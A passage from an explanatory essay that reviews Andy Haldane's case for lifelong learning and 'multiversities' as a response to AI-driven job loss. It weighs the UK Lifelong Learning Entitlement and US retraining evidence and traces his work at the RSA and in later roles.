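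Students can also borrow up to £15,415 a year for living costs, depending on their household income, where they live and how much they study. Even with the maximum loan, a worker who gave up a job with take-home pay of £25,000 a year to study full-time would have £9,585 less to live on that year, and would end it owing about £25,200 for tuition and living costs, plus interest. The government cancels any remaining debt 40 years after repayments first fall due, which limits the risk. Still, most of the entitlement's support for an adult's time away from work is a loan.

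In *What does the Lifelong Learning Entitlement mean for post-18 education?*, Tahir of the Institute for Fiscal Studies warns that financial support alone may not be enough to raise adult skills. Universities will also have to change, and Harvey-Brewin (2026) argues in *The lifelong learning entitlement means universities will need to run on two clocks* that they can make their courses modular more easily than their operations. A university that registers, timetables and supports students by the academic year is poorly set up for someone who comes back for one module every five years.

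The entitlement is also mainly for university-level study, so it does little for adults who need basic digital skills. They depend more on adult education budgets. Evans (2026) writes in *The learning age never ended. The funding just dried up* that cuts to those budgets have left millions without opportunities. According to Chowen (2026) in *Budget 2026*, the October 2026 Budget reversed one cut by restoring the union learning fund, which supports training through trade unions. It also paid for 14 mayors to help match apprentices with employers.

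Andy Burnham's government plans technical pathways from age 14, with work experience and links to local employers. Burnham promoted a similar scheme as mayor of Greater Manchester. Like Haldane's proposals, the plan aims to raise the standing of practical skills, but it fits badly with the idea of a broad education that Haldane took from Newman. The Institute for Fiscal Studies has warned that early specialisation is risky because local industries can decline and teenagers can change their minds. Those risks grow if a career lasts 60 years, unless people can return to education later.

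### Does retraining raise earnings?

The strongest evidence is American, and the results vary widely between programmes. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, randomly assigned jobseekers in 28 areas to different levels of help from the main federal employment programmes. Adding access to money for training to help from an adviser did not detectably raise earnings over the next 30 months. Some people without access to the money found training elsewhere, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Trainees also lose earnings while they study, so a longer study might have found a benefit.

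Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, followed about 300,000 displaced workers who had applied for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that combined retraining with extended unemployment benefits for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Some officials approved more applications than others, so similar workers' chances of getting help differed largely by luck. Workers gave up about $10,000 in income while retraining, but ten years later their cumulative earnings were about $50,000 higher, although the annual gain had faded to nothing by then.

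That fading supports Haldane's case. If the benefit of one course lasts about ten years, someone with a 60-year career will need several, and a system that lets adults return to education is more useful than one good course at 40.

Training for specific industries has produced some of the best results. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that screened applicants, taught them technical and social skills and prepared them for jobs in industries with strong demand. The programmes raised earnings by 12% or more. But the participants were low-wage workers, few of whom were experienced staff displaced by machines, and screening excludes some of the people who need help most. The programmes can also be expensive. Year Up, which gives young adults six months of training followed by a six-month internship, cost about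 $28,000 per participant. At that price, training 7 million people would cost nearly $200 billion.

The most relevant study for AI is *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025). They used records of 1.6 million training spells in federal programmes between 2012 and 2023, and compared trainees with similar people who had received only job-search help. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI gained from training, though about 25% less than those from less exposed occupations. Exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training.

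This suggests that displaced clerks should not all learn to work with AI, and it somewhat supports Haldane's preference for breadth. People were not randomly assigned to training, though, and those who sign up may be more determined than those who don't. The data also end in 2023, when AI could do far less of the work that trainees might move into.

### What if there are too few jobs?

Mughal and Zafar (2026), of the University of Bath, argue in *Britain cannot upskill its way out of the youth jobs crisis* that courses cannot help young people much if nobody is hiring. About a million people in the UK aged 16 to 24 are not in work, education or training. According to a government-commissioned review by the former minister Alan Milburn, 84% of them want to be, and 15% already have a degree. Vacancies fell to 707,000 between May and July 2026, the lowest level in more than five years. Mughal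 and Zafar conclude that entry-level jobs are disappearing and that technical education cannot bring them back.

They are right that the number of jobs matters, but their evidence doesn't show that training is useless. Some of those young people may lack the skills for the vacancies that exist, and weak hiring has causes besides AI, such as rising labour costs. The objection is also weaker for displaced adults, who often have years of experience to offer. It is strongest for those who have to start again in a new occupation, because they need entry-level jobs too.

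Haldane's reply is in the less-noticed half of his plan, the clinics for weak firms. If the clinics made these firms more productive, some would grow and hire, but others would use the same advice to manage with fewer staff, so employment could rise or fall. Attaching training to a job from the start, as apprenticeships do, is a surer answer. The government has also promised a jobs guarantee.

Daniel Susskind, an economist at Gresham College in London, distinguishes frictional technological unemployment, in which there are jobs but displaced workers cannot take them up, from structural technological unemployment, in which there is not enough work for everyone. In 2018 Haldane cited a book by Susskind and his father, Richard, among works arguing that technological unemployment was more likely this time. But Susskind (2026), in *Education*, expects the unemployment to be mainly frictional for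 now and in the medium term. He considers more education one of the best responses to frictional unemployment, though an imperfect one, because skills are only one of the reasons people can't take up available work. He thinks education is ineffective against structural unemployment.

Haldane could accept all of this, since he never claimed to know which kind of unemployment was coming. Susskind's other argument is harder for him to answer. Susskind doubts that anyone knows enough about the future to identify and teach "future-proof" skills beyond the reach of AI. Haldane tried to identify such skills with his list of head, hands and heart, and machines have already caught up with parts of it. This criticism is less damaging to the multiversity than to the list, because if nobody can predict which skills will last, people have more reason to study broadly and to return when the prediction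 fails.

### Income while people retrain

Haldane had set income support aside in Oxford, although displaced workers need something to live on while they retrain, and the 2019 preface did not fill this gap. In a speech in February 2020, he called income insecurity the economic scourge of the early twenty-first century for the UK, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Bank of England chief economist lays out the costs of income insecurity* (2020). He contrasted Britain's high employment in 2020 with the years around 1980, when unemployment reached about 11% but people with jobs could generally expect their incomes to keep rising. His diagnosis concerned insecurity among people in work rather than how to pay displaced workers while they study.

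Others have proposed such schemes. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out insurance for American workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 policies and favours a negative income tax, under which the state tops up the incomes of people who earn too little. A team of AI agents assessed the policies, so the ranking can't replace a trial.

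In early 2026, Jason Stockwood, then Britain's investment minister, suggested that workers in industries wiped out by AI might need "some sort of UBI" (universal basic income) and a lifelong learning mechanism so that they could retrain (Fortune, 2026). That would combine the two kinds of institution that Haldane had separated, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did on a smaller scale. But basic income was not official government policy, according to The Guardian's *Universal basic income could be used to soften hit from AI job*.

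## Education and work at the RSA and after, 2021 to 2026

Haldane could propose new institutions at the Bank of England but could not build them. In September 2021 he became chief executive of the RSA, a charity that already ran education projects. The RSA was founded in 1754 and has about 30,000 members, called Fellows. When the RSA (2021) announced his appointment, Haldane named technology, longevity, inequality and the environment as the new challenges facing societies.

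Haldane told O'Brien in *Andy Haldane in conversation* that think tanks, membership organisations and innovation hubs were "ten a penny", but that only the RSA combined all three. In principle it could research an idea, find Fellows willing to try it and run a pilot. He also wanted a "new localism" that gave communities and charities a bigger role. For his first six months at the RSA, he also worked as the senior civil servant for levelling up, the government's programme to narrow the gaps between regions.

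### The Royal Society essay

In 2022 Haldane wrote *Better education, better productivity* for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Its main subject was slow growth, not job losses. UK productivity had been rising by 2% to 2.5% a year, he wrote, but had stalled since the financial crisis of 2008. (The higher rate can only describe recent decades, since his own average for the period since 1750 was 1.1%.)

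He blamed companies that were slow to adopt innovations and workers who lacked skills, and he thought the lack of skills largely explained the slow adoption. In his view, innovations usually failed because people lacked the skills to use them, and rarely because of the technology. Britain's many weaker firms especially lacked management and technical skills. He gave no figures for this, and weak firms may also be slow to adopt innovations because they are short of money or face too little competition.

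Haldane again proposed the multiversity as the remedy. He argued that education had to stop being "a sheep-dip of the young" and that lifelong learning had to move "from slogan to reality". He expected many academic skills to lose value as AI took over the tasks that used them. Interpersonal and technical skills would gain value because they would be the hardest for machines to replicate, and subjects that crossed disciplines would be worth more than narrow ones. The essay doesn't say who would pay for these changes, although funding is a large part of making lifelong learning a reality.

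### The Edge Foundation keynote

In a keynote on 17 January 2023, Haldane (2023) gave a fuller account of what should change. He was speaking at a conference on the future of assessment held by the Edge Foundation, an education charity, and he started from three long-run forces.

The first was technology. He said most studies expected between half and three-quarters of all jobs to change significantly over the next few decades. This is a much milder claim than his 2015 estimate of 15 million jobs at risk, because a job can change a lot without disappearing. He still thought workers would need new skills on a huge scale to avoid displacement by AI, but he now also saw AI as part of the answer. The number of teachers and schools had always limited how much people could learn, and he thought AI had put "completely personalised learning" within reach.

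Longer lives would prolong the problem, because people living to 100 would have to change careers several times. Haldane acknowledged that this gets harder with age. If they managed it, the economy would gain experienced workers with up-to-date skills.

His argument about inequality was the most original part of the speech. Gaps between children open in their early years and then widen. Many pupils leave school "loathing, not loving, learning", often with few skills. They will most need to retrain later but are the least likely to do it. The OECD had found the same pattern among workers at high risk of automation. If everyone has to keep learning throughout their career, a bad experience at school therefore does more harm than it used to.

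Haldane blamed much of the damage on "chalk and talk" teaching followed by exams. He wanted pupils to learn more in teams and from experience, in small modules, and to go on mixing work and study for life. AI would adapt the teaching to each person's "learning styles and neurologies". Digital logs would record people's learning over their lives, and digital badges, which are online certificates that employers can check, would recognise particular skills.

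Haldane's appeal to learning styles is weak, because psychologists have found little good evidence that pupils learn more when teaching matches their preferred style. An AI tutor could still help by adjusting to what a pupil already knows and how fast they are progressing, so his case for personalised teaching does not depend on learning styles.

Exams are also harder to replace than he suggested. They test a narrow range of skills, but they let employers compare candidates they have never met. A badge for empathy means little unless employers trust whoever awarded it. The RSA had good reason to know this, because in the mid-nineteenth century it developed what Haldane called the world's first open, credit-carrying exams. Its exam board later became OCR, which still sets school qualifications.

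### What changed after 2018

| | Oxford speech, 2018 | Royal Society essay, 2022 | Edge keynote, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working life | 60 or perhaps 70 years | 80 years | 70 or 80 years |
| Skills | Cognitive, technical and social | Interpersonal, technical and cross-disciplinary | Three layers, from literacy to empathy |
| Assessment | Not part of the plan | Not discussed | Less use of exams, more of teamwork and badges |
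| Institutions | Multiversities, and clinics for weaker firms | Multiversities | Schools, an awards scheme and digital records |
| Inequality | Mainly between firms | Mainly between firms | Between learners, from early childhood |
| Place | Clinics in business parks attached to universities | Not discussed | One of the RSA's three themes, with people and planet |

Both later texts gave a longer working life than the Oxford speech, and the top figure of 80 years is implausible, because someone who started work at 18 would retire at 98. Haldane didn't need to exaggerate, because the gains Hyman found from retraining faded within ten years, and even a 45-year career is much longer than that.

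On skills, he repeated his forecast that technical and social abilities would become more valuable. His new idea in 2023 was the "three-layer cake", with literacy, numeracy and digital literacy at the base, academic and vocational skills for particular kinds of work in the middle, and transferable capabilities such as creativity and empathy on top. The base layer is an improvement, given the shortage of basic digital skills that his council had found in 2019. The top layer is less convincing now. He gave the speech seven weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and AI systems have since outscored people on several written tests of emotional skill.

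The keynote also partly fixed a problem in the Oxford plan, which would have reached many people after the age when, in Haldane's view, they best learn resilience and flexibility. By 2023 he wanted to start with early-years and primary education.

The essay no longer proposes clinics for weaker firms. It describes slow diffusion at length but proposes only better education. It also returns to an account of growth led by innovation and supported by institutions, and omits Haldane's 2018 argument that growth came mostly from avoiding slumps. Neither text explains how displaced workers would support themselves while they retrained.

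### Design for Life

When Haldane took over the RSA, it had a Future of Work programme, which aimed to make all work "good work" as technology changed. The RSA's *Impact report 2021–22* (2025) still included it among the main programmes. In May 2022 the organisation launched a new mission, *Design for Life*. According to the RSA's *Design for Life*, the mission aimed to enable "people, places and the planet to flourish in harmony".

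The RSA's work covered a wide range of subjects, especially at first. Its *Impact Report 2022-23* (2025) describes 12 projects, which staff had developed with more than 1,500 Fellows, partners and other participants. The *Impact report 2023-24* (2025) describes seven, on subjects such as children's play, design education, local growth plans and digital badges. None was mainly about automation. The closest the RSA had to an AI programme was a network of about 500 Fellows interested in the responsible use of AI, which had grown out of members' online discussions.

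The RSA moved away from automation as a subject while Haldane, who was best known for warning about it, was chief executive. It still worked on skills, partly through projects that predated him.

### The projects he inherited

Of the RSA's programmes, Cities of Learning came closest to lifelong learning in practice. Learners used an online platform to find courses and activities in their city, and earned badges for the skills they gained. The idea came from the United States, and the RSA had spent a year adapting it with Brighton, Plymouth and Greater Manchester when it published *The future of learning in cities* (2017). According to ELM Magazine's *Turning invisible visible*, pilots began in Plymouth and Brighton in 2018, three years before Haldane arrived.

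Under Haldane, the programme worked with Bradford, Belfast, Tees Valley, and Cambridgeshire and Peterborough. The RSA explained that local leaders, employers and teachers agreed which skills their area needed and designed badges for them. By 2023 the participating areas had issued more than 25,000 badges, in subjects from interview technique to construction. More than 600 organisations were using the RSA's badge standard, and some further education colleges used badges for skills that their formal qualifications did not cover.

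Haldane and the RSA's chair called the first phase successful. But badges only record what people completed. To find out whether this helped them, the RSA would have had to compare the later jobs or pay of people who earned badges with those of similar people who didn't. It chose better measures for the next phase, which it renamed Regions of Learning. These included smaller skills shortages and fewer people out of work, but the 2023-24 report presented them as aims rather than results.

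The much older Student Design Awards turned 100 in 2024. They set students practical problems and drew 534 entries from 22 countries in 2022-23. The RSA also ran workshops for entrants, and 90% of participants said these helped them gain or improve skills. That is encouraging, though people often rate workshops highly without learning much from them.

Haldane's RSA turned the awards from a single-winner competition into RSA Spark, a course offering badges, industry contacts and help with starting a business. In 2024 he and the chair said Spark was for everyone from pupils to entrepreneurs, with a focus on "those furthest from learning". According to the RSA's *Impact Report 2024-25* (2025), by its launch in March 2025 Spark was concentrating on higher education students, because the RSA had the greatest reach there. That was probably sensible for a small charity, but university students are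 not the people Haldane had worried about in the Edge keynote.

### The projects he began

The three-layer cake became the Capabilities for Life framework, which the RSA published in early 2024. It sets out ten transferable capabilities, such as collaboration and critical thinking, at three levels. The "human-centric" level covers connecting with other people, and the other two cover self-awareness and the wider environment. People downloaded the framework more than 450 times in three months, which shows some interest but doesn't show whether anyone became more creative or better at working with others.

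Through Playful Green Planet, the RSA acted on Haldane's argument about the early years by giving children places for creative play in nature, though any effect on their working lives is decades away. In 2024 the RSA planned to reach 2,000 children by 2026 and provide 150,000 hours of play, or 75 hours each. A year later it had lottery funding for pilots in Dundee and Hull, and a new target of at least 2,000 children and 24,000 hours in each city. The new target doubled the number of children but cut the play time to 12 hours each. When Haldane left, the Dundee pilot had opened a scavenger hunt that drew 100 visitors on its first day, and the Hull pilot was due to launch in June 2026.

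In their research on social capital, the RSA and its partners analysed six billion Facebook friendships, following American work by the economist Raj Chetty. They found that friendships between richer and poorer people were strongly related to future earnings and social mobility. This complicates the case for teaching social skills, since some of the benefit may come from whom people know rather than how well they get on with others. However, the study didn't test any RSA project, and places with more of these friendships may differ in other ways that raise earnings.

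Much of the rest was advocacy, some of it effective. The RSA reported that the Labour Party had adopted its proposal for a legal duty on local areas to write prosperity plans. The RSA's main campaign on skills was the Digital Badging Commission, which it set up with the vocational technology charity Ufi in May 2024. Ufi's *Announcing the Digital Badging Commission* (2024) names Rebecca Garrod-Waters and Chris Husbands as the commission's chairs.

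The commission finished its work after Haldane left. The Digital Badging Commission's *From skills to growth* (2025) recommends adding badges to education after 16, including courses under the Lifelong Learning Entitlement. It also calls for a register of trustworthy badges and a national "skills wallet", an online record of a person's qualifications and badges. This is a serious attempt to solve the problem of trust, but school leavers would get the most from the wallet at first because theirs would already contain their exam results, while adults in work, including those most at risk of displacement, would start with an empty one.

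The commission's economic case is also mostly about hiring. Its modelling, which it calls illustrative, puts the gains from faster hiring at £1.6 billion to £5.3 billion a year, and those from better reskilling and staff retention at £290 million. On these figures, badges would do far more to help employers find skills that people already have than to help workers gain new ones. That is worthwhile, but less ambitious than the multiversity.

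### Leaving the RSA

Haldane announced in early 2025 that he would retire that summer, and the RSA lists him as chief executive until June. His successor, David Joseph, was due to start in September. The RSA lost £1.9 million in the year to March 2025, including £0.8 million on investments, though it still had general reserves of £8.3 million. In September 2023, during a pay dispute under Haldane, staff had voted to strike for the first time in the organisation's history.

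Haldane left the RSA with several pilots and a well-developed plan for badges, but no institution on the scale he had called for in his Oxford speech. The charity, which had 111 staff in 2023, was too small to build one alone. It could have tested parts of the idea properly, for instance by offering badged courses to some displaced workers and comparing their later earnings with those of similar workers who had no offer. Its published results from his time there are mostly counts, targets and participants' opinions.

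### His roles since 2025

Haldane became Chancellor of the University of Sheffield, where he had studied economics, in November 2025. The post is mainly ceremonial, so it does not give him the power to turn Sheffield into a multiversity. At his installation in January 2026, he said he wanted stronger links between the university and industry to help graduates find work, according to the University of Sheffield (2026). He was speaking about new graduates, not mid-career workers, and did not mention AI.

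He also chairs the industrial board of the university's Advanced Manufacturing Research Centre. This may be the more relevant job, because the centre works with manufacturers on new technology, much as he had wanted his clinics to do with weaker firms.

Since February 2026 he has been president of the British Chambers of Commerce, which represents local business groups. His reported comments in that role have mostly concerned tax, trade and growth. His June essay in *Britain after Brexit* (Haldane, 2026) argues that a run of crises has scarred the economy psychologically and that the state must rethink its role in creating growth. Before the October Budget he urged the Chancellor to "do no further harm" to business (Ingham, 2026, *Haldane urges Chancellor to "do no further harm" to business at Budget*). Only 17% of firms in the Chambers' data planned to invest more. Any new plan he may have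 set out for AI, jobs and skills since leaving the RSA has attracted far less attention than these comments.

The Chambers itself has been more active on the subject. In November the British Chambers of Commerce (2026) published a collection of essays on AI adoption, including one by Euan Blair, founder of the training company Multiverse, on teaching AI skills in every apprenticeship. The emphasis on adopting technology as well as inventing it is close to what Haldane said about diffusion in 2018. But the essays give their authors' own views, which the Chambers doesn't necessarily endorse, so they aren't evidence of what its president thinks.

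In June 2026 Haldane was reported to be advising Andy Burnham, who was then preparing a possible bid to lead the Labour Party and has since become prime minister. As mayor of Greater Manchester, Burnham had promoted a scheme similar to the government's technical pathways from age 14, so the idea need not have come from Haldane.

His position at the Chambers could make it awkward for him to support paid time off for employees to learn, which was among a set of recommendations he praised in 2019. Employers would bear much of the cost, and he now speaks for employers who want their costs to stop rising. He could resolve this by asking the state to pay for the time, or by persuading firms that training pays for itself, though the study he oversaw at the Industrial Strategy Council found that many employers were unsure it did.
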